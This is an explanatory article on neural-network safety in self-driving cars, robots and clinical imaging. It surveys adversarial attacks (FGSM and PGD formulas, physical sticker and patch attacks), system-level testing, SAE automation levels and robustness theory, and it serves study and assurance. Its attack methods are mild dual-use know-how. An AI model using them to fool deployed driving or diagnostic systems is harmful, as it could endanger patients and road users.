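# Deep learning safety in autonomous driving and healthcare: deployment risks and robustness assurance

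## How neural networks are used in cars, robots and clinics, and how they fail

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Instead of writing its rules by hand, engineers show the network examples with known answers and adjust its parameters, which are millions of numbers, step by step to reduce the loss, a score of how wrong each output is. These networks now find pedestrians in camera images, guide robot arms and check medical scans for disease, and a wrong output in these settings can injure someone. The danger is hard to judge because a network can fail on an input that looks, to a person, just like the ones it handles well, and because the other parts of the system may correct its mistake or pass it on.

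### A camera frame in a driving system

Suppose a car's camera captures a pedestrian about to step out from behind a parked van. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes, module by module, how the classical design processes sensor data. The system first combines the camera frame with readings from other sensors, such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). A localisation layer compares the combined data with a stored map to work out where the car is. The perception module then finds and classifies objects, ideally including the pedestrian, and estimates their speed. The prediction module forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds. The planning module uses those forecasts to choose a safe and comfortable path, and the control module turns the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

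The modular design lets engineers debug and replace each module separately, but the connections between modules are a weakness. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that passing data between modules can discard sensor information. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) notes that errors also accumulate from one module to the next. For example, if the perception module misses a pedestrian, the prediction module cannot forecast that person's movement, and the planner plans as if the pedestrian were not there.

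The alternative is end-to-end driving, in which engineers train one system to turn sensor input into a trajectory or control commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, was the first version to replace the company's entire driving stack with a single network. Guan and colleagues show that many current end-to-end designs still have intermediate stages, such as maps of occupied space. They count as end-to-end because training adjusts every stage to improve the final driving behaviour.

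The robotaxi company Waymo uses a design that falls between these two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data. It also describes a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate onboard validation layer checks that path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that the vision-language model closely resembles what Tesla and the British company Wayve describe, and that Waymo adds the fast sensor-fusion encoder.

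The effect of an attack on a neural network depends heavily on the rest of the system. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, catalogued nine open-source driving agents from a competition held in CARLA, a driving simulator. In most of them, the network outputs waypoints, a short list of positions the car should pass through, and a conventional controller sets the steering and throttle to follow them. Two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, ignore the waypoints if they point too far away from the next GPS target, and steer towards the target instead. An attacker could therefore fool the network completely without making the car leave its lane. Fooling one network is a model-level success, while a system-level success means that the whole vehicle, robot or clinical process does something wrong.

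### An X-ray in a clinic, an instruction to a robot

A diagnostic classifier has fewer steps between input and output. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built one to detect pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. They started with ResNet-50, a network that already recognised everyday photographs, and trained it further on chest X-rays labelled either "pneumothorax" or "no finding", holding back about 15% of the patients for testing. Such a network takes an X-ray as a grid of brightness values and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is compared with a threshold to decide whether to flag the X-ray.

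In a hospital, the flag might move the image up a radiologist's queue or appear as an outline around the suspect area. The radiologist reads the image and writes the report that the treating doctor acts on. Unlike a driver at speed, the radiologist usually has time to disagree with the software, but that helps only if the radiologist notices that something is wrong.

Many recent robot controllers use a vision-language-action model, which extends the vision-language model to movement. For example, a camera photographs a table and a user types "put the cup in the sink". The model cuts the image into patches and the sentence into word fragments, converts both into lists of numbers and processes them together. In a common design, it then produces an action much as a chatbot produces its next word. The action is a few numbers that specify how far to move the gripper in each direction, how to turn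 it and whether to close it. The motors carry out the movement, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats. One bad movement changes the next picture, so errors can build on each other. An attacker can also manipulate the typed instruction as well as the camera image.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered such inputs for deep networks and gave them their name. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's task into a compact form. Let $x$ be an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the loss. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

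$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The number ε, called the perturbation budget, is the largest change that the analyst assumes an attacker can make. The symbol ∞ means that the limit applies to each pixel separately, so every pixel may change, but none by more than ε. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet with an ε equal to the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The theory section discusses why such a small change can have such a large effect.

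Attackers find δ using the gradient of the loss, which is also the main tool of training. The gradient shows how to change each number to raise or lower the loss fastest. Engineers use it to adjust the parameters and lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step. It computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then shifts the pixel by the full ε in that direction.

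$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel past the budget, the method pulls it back to the limit. PGD takes more computation and finds worse failures. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better. They could not exclude rare points with a far higher loss, so PGD is a hard test, but passing it does not prove that a network is robust.

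### What the attacker knows, and what the attacker can touch

Computing a gradient requires the network's parameters, and an attack made with full knowledge of them is called a white-box attack. Few real attackers would have that knowledge. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system performs against the worst possible adversary, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

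An attacker without the model's parameters can send it many inputs and observe the outputs; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Alternatively, in a black-box transfer attack, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, builds adversarial examples on it with white-box methods, and uses them on the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake. Transfer can work surprisingly well, but results vary widely. When Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits until one model got all of them wrong, other models got between 2% and 87% of the same digits wrong, depending on the pair of models. Medicine may be an easy target for transfer attacks, since Finlayson and colleagues observe that nearly all of the most successful published imaging models started from the same small set of pretrained networks.

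A physical attack changes the scene or the sensor signal rather than the digital file. Examples in Vassilev and colleagues' survey include printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers on road signs. The per-pixel budget suits these attacks poorly because a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot and the rest not at all. The sticker must also keep working as the distance, angle and light change. Wong and colleagues therefore optimised each printed patch over many views of the same place, adding terms to the objective to keep its colours printable. They did not try to hide the patch because they assumed nobody in the car would be watching. Their attack was also white-box, meaning the attacker knew the network's parameters.

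### Attack, shift and ordinary error

Deliberate attacks are one of three sources of failure. Another is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen without anyone intending it, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to serve an older population, a robot moves to a kitchen with different lighting, or a car is first driven in snow. A driving network can also cause the shift itself. Guan and colleagues describe how a network trained to copy skilled human drivers enters situations that rarely appear in its training data once it drifts slightly off their line. It then makes a larger error and may end up off the route or in a collision.

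The remaining source of failure is ordinary error on familiar data. A classifier that correctly labels 98 of 100 typical X-rays still mislabels two, even with no attacker involved.

Developers usually report test accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples held back from training. Those examples normally come from the same collection as the training data, here called $D$, so the test estimates how the network performs on average over $D$. Distribution shift replaces $D$ with some other collection $D'$, which the test never sampled. An attack keeps $D$ but replaces each image with the worst one inside the budget, so the relevant quantity becomes

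$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

the average of the worst cases. A model can do very well on the ordinary average and terribly on this one. Goodfellow and colleagues had a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. After FGSM with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the error rate was 99%. That is a generous budget, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.

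Random noise is a poor test of whether neural networks can withstand an attack. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to some images of digits that the digits were hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. Much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero.

High test accuracy is therefore evidence only about ordinary errors, and even then it can be misleading. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, a program that always answers "no finding" is 98% accurate and misses every case. Research on attacks does not cover every failure either. Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude inaccuracy in non-adversarial settings from their field.

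### Who is in charge when the network is wrong

The harm an error does depends partly on whether a person is supposed to catch it. For cars, the usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an international engineering society. Its main division is between Levels 0 to 2, which support a driver, and Levels 3 to 5, which are automated driving, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021).

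| Level | SAE's name | Who drives or supervises | Who takes over if the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Person | Person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Person | Person |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System, while engaged | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | System, within set conditions | System |
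| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System |

A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. It describes the role that the design gives each party, whatever they actually do, so a driver who looks at a phone while a Level 2 feature steers is still the driver. The "set conditions" of Level 4 are the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the maker intends the system to work, known as its operational design domain. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's cars at that level. In Austin, the cars began inside a mapped boundary, which the company widened as it gathered operational data.

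Carmakers also use the label "Level 2++", which is not one of SAE's six levels. Nebot and Berrio Perez apply it to systems that do nearly all the driving in a city while a person watches and stays ready to intervene. Such a car can feel driverless, but its safety still depends on that person. Carmakers do not always release lower-level systems first. The Korea Daily's *Hyundai autonomous driving* (2026) reports that Hyundai is launching Level 4 robotaxis in the United States, while its Level 2++ personal cars are not due until 2028.

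Clinical software can similarly be assistive or autonomous. Assistive AI offers a finding, and a clinician makes the decision. Autonomous AI issues a result, such as a referral to a specialist, without needing a clinician to confirm it first. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the US first approved a computer-vision program for diagnosis without a clinician's input on April 11, 2018. They warn that having a human reader does not remove the risk, since someone could still manipulate the output the reader relies on. People also tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which is called automation bias.

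Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers may set out that argument in a document called a safety case. Robustness, meaning correct behaviour when inputs change within a stated range, can be part of the evidence. Ruan, Yi and Huang (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning*, call resistance to adversarial changes "a very specific notion of robustness". For example, a pneumothorax classifier that withstands every change up to ε may still fail on portable X-rays from an emergency ward. If a hospital means to use it there, assurance needs evidence from that ward, including how doctors respond when the classifier flags an X-ray.

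## What reviews of the research literature report

A literature review collects the published studies on a question and reports what they show together. Reviewers choose papers by judgement in a narrative review, while in a systematic review they set the search query and selection rules in advance so that others can repeat the selection. Since 2018, both kinds of review on neural network safety have mostly reported that researchers can fool most of the networks they test, that defences lag behind attacks, and that engineers have no mature method for showing that a network is safe enough to drive a car or read a scan.

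### Reviews from 2018 to 2023

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) bases its criteria for trusting a network on practice in carmaking and aviation, where a manufacturer has to show an authority that a product works before selling it and be able to explain any unexpected behaviour later. The survey covers 202 papers, most of them from after 2017, on verification, testing, attacks and defences, and interpretability (the study of why a network gives a particular output).

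Verification means proving mathematically that a property holds, for example that no change within the budget ε alters the label of a given image. If the property does not hold, the method returns a counterexample. The problem is NP-hard, so computing time can grow very rapidly with the size of the network, and exact proofs were practical only for small networks. Testing requires less computation. Engineers run the network on many inputs, often chosen to activate as many neurons as possible, and look for errors. This works on large networks but cannot prove that no errors remain. Huang and colleagues thought that attack and defence techniques could not directly certify a network, because these techniques do not produce clear evidence of safety.

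*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) draws on more than two decades of research to examine how engineers build a network, not just the finished product. It divides the work into four stages: managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage, it lists what a safety argument needs, which methods can supply it and what is still missing. For example, a self-driving car for the UK has to recognise British road signs, and engineers first express that requirement through the images they collect. Any gap in the images therefore leaves the requirement incomplete, and later tests on similar images may not reveal the problem. The AMLAS method, which the section on safety cases covers, builds on these stages.

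*A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues, 2019) covers 59 studies of AI and vehicle safety, selected from 4,870 papers. Some researchers saw AI as the main way to make vehicles safer, while others thought it made vehicle safety harder to assure. The review called for "a serious safety agenda" in future work.

Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, compared machine learning with established safety engineering. They started from key papers and software standards, worked outwards through conferences, journals and Google Scholar, and reviewed 300 papers. They identified five places where the usual standards do not fit:

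- Nobody can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like, so the training data have to stand in for one.
- An inspector cannot trace a requirement to a particular line of code, because the behaviour comes from a very large number of parameters.
- Engineers cannot test or verify every image that a camera might record.
- Some errors remain even on ordinary test data, and more appear in use.
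- A monitor that detects software crashes does not detect a wrong label, and the network's own confidence score is an unreliable warning.

Mohseni and colleagues also cite an analysis by Salay and colleagues, who found that about 40% of software safety methods do not apply to machine learning models. Mohseni and colleagues define safety as a property of the whole system, but their review deals with single components.

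Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, considered city driving and medical devices. Their paper argues for a method and is not a systematic review. They concluded that existing work could not give provable guarantees for such systems. Approximate verification methods could handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern networks have millions. Bensalem and colleagues therefore gave up on proving that failures never happen and proposed a statistical guarantee:

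$$P(\mathrm{err} \le \eta) > 1-\alpha$$

Here err is the chance that the network is wrong on an input in actual use, η is the highest error rate that the engineers will accept, and α is the risk that the guarantee is mistaken. With η = 0.001 and α = 0.05, about 3,000 independent random inputs without an error would be enough. But at that error rate, a network that processes 30 camera frames a second could still give almost two wrong outputs a minute. A useful guarantee for driving would need a much smaller η and far more data, and it would hold only while inputs came from the same distribution as the test inputs. It would not cover an attacker who picks the worst inputs.

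Bensalem and colleagues would get such a guarantee by running a monitor beside the network. The monitor sorts past inputs into regions where the network was right and regions where it was wrong. It accepts a new output if the input falls in a good region and rejects it if the input falls in a bad one. The difficulty is making the monitor strict enough to be safe without rejecting so many outputs that the system becomes useless. The method needs one estimate of how often the monitor is right within each region and another of how often new inputs fall inside the known regions. Bensalem and colleagues left combining the two estimates to future work.

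### How many studies tested a whole vehicle

None of this shows how often a fooled network leads to a crash. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), counted how many driving-security studies had tested this. Their 53 papers came from the leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics from 2017 to 2021, with a few well-known works from elsewhere, and contained 63 attacks and defences. Researchers had tested only 16 of the 63 (25.4%) at system level, meaning that they ran the full driving software and each action changed what the car sensed next. For object detection by camera, the most studied target, the figure was 7.4%. By comparison, almost all attack studies on drones included such a test, as did 94% of those on speech recognition.

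One likely reason is the money and work required. Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 for a suitable test vehicle, and adapting a simulator takes a lot of work. The omission matters because later parts of the software can compensate for an earlier error. A tracker, for instance, follows each object from frame to frame, so the system does not lose a car that the detector misses for a moment. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack can succeed against a camera detector up to 98% of the time and still not affect the tracker's results.

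In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving* (2023), Wang and colleagues tested representative earlier physical adversarial attacks in closed-loop driving, and none caused a collision or traffic violation. The attacks had ignored basic facts about the vehicle, such as how hard it can brake and where its sensors sit, so their failure does not show that cars are safe from such attacks. According to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the success rate rose by about 70% when the researchers designed an attack around those facts.

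That taxonomy is the most direct attempt to collect system-level evidence. It draws on a search of three databases for papers from January 2017 to January 2024, which found 9,748 records. Filtering by journal and conference cut these to 1,125, and reading titles and abstracts left 30. Following citations raised the number to 50, of which 21 met the criteria after a full reading. The ratio of 21 to 9,748 does not measure the share of attacks that affect a vehicle. The query used little more than words for autonomy, vehicles and attacks, so it returned much unrelated work, and the filter removed whole journals because of their titles.

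Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues included a paper only if it reported a system-level failure, such as a crash or a car leaving the road. Their catalogue therefore shows that such failures are possible and how they happen, but not how often attacks on whole vehicles fail. It covers only land and air vehicles, not ships, submarines or spacecraft.

### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Newer reviews pay more attention to the whole system, but they still describe the defences as inadequate. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) reports that researchers lack common evaluation criteria and often neglect both working defences and the effects of attacks on vehicle control. *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* (Chi, Msahli and colleagues, 2025) finds that defenders usually have the advantage against digital attacks but struggle against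 physical ones, where the attacker has more freedom.

*Deep Learning Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Ibrahum, Hussain and Hong, 2024) reviews attacks and defences "from a safety perspective". It organises the risks using ideas from SOTIF, the part of automotive safety that deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) criticises that review for concentrating on risk scenarios without linking the point of attack to weaknesses elsewhere in the vehicle and to the quality of the defences.

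Their own review followed PRISMA, a standard for reporting systematic reviews, and narrowed 1,041 records to 237 papers. They used these papers to trace how an attack can pass from perception into planning and control. They argue that a defence for a vehicle has to run in real time, adapt to new attacks, give interpretable results and use little computing power, and they scored 30 defences on these criteria. Only 79 of the 237 papers are specific to autonomous systems. The other 158 concern computer vision in general, so much of the evidence about vehicles comes from work on ordinary image recognition.

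Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, deals with failures that need no attacker. A silent failure happens when a robot or vehicle carries out an action that its true situation makes unsafe, or that it has too little evidence to justify, while all its software appears to be working. Or gives the example of a warehouse robot told to move to a pallet. It needs a stopping distance of

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m,$$

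where $v$ is its speed, τ the delay before it reacts, $a$ its braking deceleration and $m$ a safety margin. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres. If something blocks the robot's view and it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should not go ahead. But a filter for harmful instructions would pass "move to the target pallet", and a motor controller that trusts an outdated map would pass the speed.

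In a survey of eleven lines of research, including robot models, safe control and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, Or found that none supplied a complete check between a model's proposed action and its execution. Each addresses part of the check and assumes the rest is in place. Or, who runs a company called STATE16, selected sources for their relevance to this problem and does not claim to have covered the whole field. The finding is best read as a well-illustrated argument that these lines of research do not yet combine into a complete check.

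*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 705 studies from January 2020 to August 2026. Foundation models are networks that developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. The review compared ways of adapting them to medical images and found that none was consistently best. It also recorded what evidence each study gave of readiness for the clinic. Only 173 studies, or 24.5%, had confirmed validation on independent outside data. Ten, or 1.4%, reported on calibration (whether a model that is 90% confident is right 90% of the time) or on uncertainty. Missing evidence does not mean that a model would fail in a new hospital, but it leaves the hospital with little basis for predicting how the model will perform. The review supports the claim that assurance is immature, but it does not measure attacks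 and so does not show that medical models are easy to fool.

### Problems with counting papers

The number of papers on a danger measures how much attention researchers have paid to it. It cannot give a rate of harm because it is not divided by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or scans read. Some reviewers also chose the proportions themselves. Mohseni and colleagues, for example, balanced the number of papers across safety topics.

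The proportion of attacks to defences in a review depends heavily on what the review counts. Of the 63 entries that Shen and colleagues counted, 85.7% were attacks and 14.3% were defences. Among the 79 papers specific to autonomous systems in the review by Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, 33 were about defences and 19 about attacks. Part of the difference may be real growth in defence research after 2021. But Shen and colleagues counted only effective defences against a narrow class of driving attacks, while Lopez Pellicer and colleagues also counted benchmarks and surveys of defences. The way researchers test defences is better evidence that defences lag behind attacks. Only three of the eight defence papers that Shen and colleagues found had tried an adaptive attack, which is designed to get around the particular defence being tested.

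Success rates are just as hard to combine, because the studies make different assumptions about the attacker. Among the 21 studies in Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues' taxonomy, one has the attacker paint three white dots on the road, while another has the attacker alter the weights inside the driving network. The taxonomy also lists an attack that slows down a car's perception and causes crashes with a 95% success rate, but that figure applies only to one attack under specific assumptions about access and traffic. How much the attacker had to know was among the points the reviewers disagreed about most when classifying the studies, partly because some papers did not state it clearly. Two-thirds of the attacks in Shen and colleagues' review were white-box, and only 9.3% were black-box.

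Researchers also tend to attack systems they can access. Typical targets in the taxonomy are published networks such as YOLOv5, driving agents in the CARLA simulator, and Baidu's Apollo software running in simulation. A company's cars may use different networks, extra sensors and checks that outsiders cannot see. For this reason, tests on commercially sold cars carry particular weight in the section on driving systems.

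Agreement among reviews is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because they cover some of the same papers and sometimes share authors. Xiaowei Huang, for example, led the 2018 survey and co-wrote both Bensalem and colleagues' paper and the 2021 work with Ruan and Yi.

The older reviews are also dated. In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry mostly used modular driving systems and that end-to-end designs were only for demonstration. By 2024, Tesla's Full Self-Driving was using a single end-to-end network on city streets. More than 86% of the work that Shen and colleagues reviewed targeted perception, and none of it examined prediction or planning, so its results do not transfer directly to a car in which one network does all three.

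## Why small changes to an input can change the output

Researchers have several explanations for why networks withstand random noise but not much smaller adversarial changes, and why attacks transfer between networks. Which explanation is right matters for safety, because better training could remove the weakness if it comes from how engineers train networks, but if it comes from the data, a robust network may have to be less accurate on ordinary inputs.

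### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who knows the weights can increase the score by raising every input that has a positive weight and lowering every input that has a negative one. If each of the $n$ inputs changes by $\varepsilon$ and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$.

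For example, a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker changes each value by 1/255 of the full brightness range, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The score shifts by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59.$$

If the changes are the same size but have random signs, about half of them raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. What remains typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

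$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.0015.$$

The attack is about 388 times as effective as the noise, and 388 is the square root of 150,528.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close to linear over short distances because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. The success of the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear, supports this. With ε = 0.25, it made one network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits. Training the same kind of network on digits with random noise of that size lowered the error rate under attack only to 86.2%.

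Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the square-root rule to deep networks. The rule holds, up to a constant factor, if the decision boundary (the set of inputs on which two classes tie) is nearly flat around the image. They also considered an attacker who can only combine $m$ randomly chosen patterns. The smallest successful change is then about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as large as it would be without that restriction. If $m$ is 1% of $n$, it is only ten times as large, so a change can be mostly random and still be too faint to notice. They tested this on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each, and the average result was within 10% of the prediction.

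The number of inputs does not fully explain the effect. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the original score also grows as inputs are added. In the example above, suppose the average images of two classes differ by 0.5 in every brightness value, always in the direction of the weights. Their scores then differ by about 75, and the attack's shift of 0.59 is harmless. If they differ by only 0.002 per value, the scores differ by 0.30, and the same attack can move an image from one class well into the other. The attack therefore works when the model depends on very small differences in each pixel.

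Tanay and Griffin tested whether a linear classifier is easier to fool when images have more pixels. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave the classifier over 50 times as many pixels per image, but fooling it on 99% of the digits took about the same change per pixel as before. They also created two classes of image that differed only in whether the right half was black or white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, and it could be fooled only by changing the right half enough for a person to see the difference.

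One explanation is that the decision boundary can tilt. Training has to separate the images it is given, but it barely constrains the boundary in directions where those images hardly vary. A boundary that tilts in one of these directions can pass very close to many images and still classify all of them correctly.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how wide a range of images a network assigns to one class. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. After many repetitions, they estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard classifier of 224 × 224 images, the estimate was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. If the region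 that a network classifies as "cat" extends in that many directions, almost any image lies near it.

Among 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more accurate under attack. This is a correlation, and some of the measured variation may be left over from the noise that every sample started as.

### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks learn to depend on faint patterns because those patterns help predict the label. Training lowers the loss by using any predictive pattern, whether or not a person can see it.

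They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still agrees after the attacker has made the worst change allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

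A nonrobust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. For instance, an attacker using changes of 1/255 could reverse a faint texture that is more common in pictures of dogs, but could not remove a dog's ears.

Ilyas and colleagues looked for such features in CIFAR-10, a collection of small, ordinary photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a particular wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. In one version, all images from the same original class received the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be relabelled as cats. To a person, the new collection looked like unaltered photographs with wrong labels.

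Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. Learning from what a person could see in the training images would have led the network to the wrong class, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, accuracy was 63.3%.

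This also helps explain why attacks built on one network can fool others. If the faint patterns are in the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered using a single original network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks built on the original network.

Nonrobust features do not account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in the weights of a particular network. Researchers also disagree about what nonrobust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than quirks of the data set. *Adversarial Examples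 Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful outside training on labelled examples.

### Whether a network can be both accurate and robust

If nonrobust features help a network on ordinary images, giving them up should reduce accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple statistical model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). In the model, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of $d$ weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

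With $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has the same sign as the label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can change each weak feature's mean from +0.03 to −0.03, so the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, which is +1 or −1.

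To be right more than 95% of the time, a classifier must sometimes overrule the strong feature because the weak ones disagree with it. But an attack on a typical example creates the same disagreement, and the classifier then overrules the strong feature when it is correct. If $e$ is the error rate on ordinary examples, Tsipras and colleagues' theorem gives

$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,e,$$

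which is $19e$ when $p$ is 0.95. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one with 96% at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% in both cases. More training data would not help, because even someone who knew the exact probabilities would face the same choice.

The result depends on the model's assumptions that no robust feature is perfect, that the two classes overlap, and that the attacker's budget is at least 2η, which is enough to reverse the weak features.

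Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, raised the strongest objection to treating the conflict between accuracy and robustness as unavoidable. They argued that real image classes do not seem to overlap. For pairs of images from different classes, they measured the largest difference in any one brightness value. In CIFAR-10, even the closest such pair of training images differed by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly seven times the 0.031 by which an attacker is usually allowed to change each value. The gap was at least three times the attacker's limit in all four image datasets they checked, after they set aside a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

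Suppose images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. Then an accurate classifier that is robust to changes smaller than $r$ must exist. One such classifier chooses the class that contains the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, it is still within $r$ of its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

Yang and colleagues concluded that current training methods cause the loss of accuracy in networks trained to be robust. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to one of these methods. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% on unaltered images and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. A standard network with dropout was still more accurate on unaltered images, at 96.66%.

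Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that the ideal classifier may be too complicated for a network of practical size. They proved that for some well-separated data, the network size needed to resist attacks on new examples grows exponentially with the number of values in each input, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. Resisting attacks on the training examples takes a far smaller network, which fits the common finding that networks resist attacks on training images much better than attacks on new ones.

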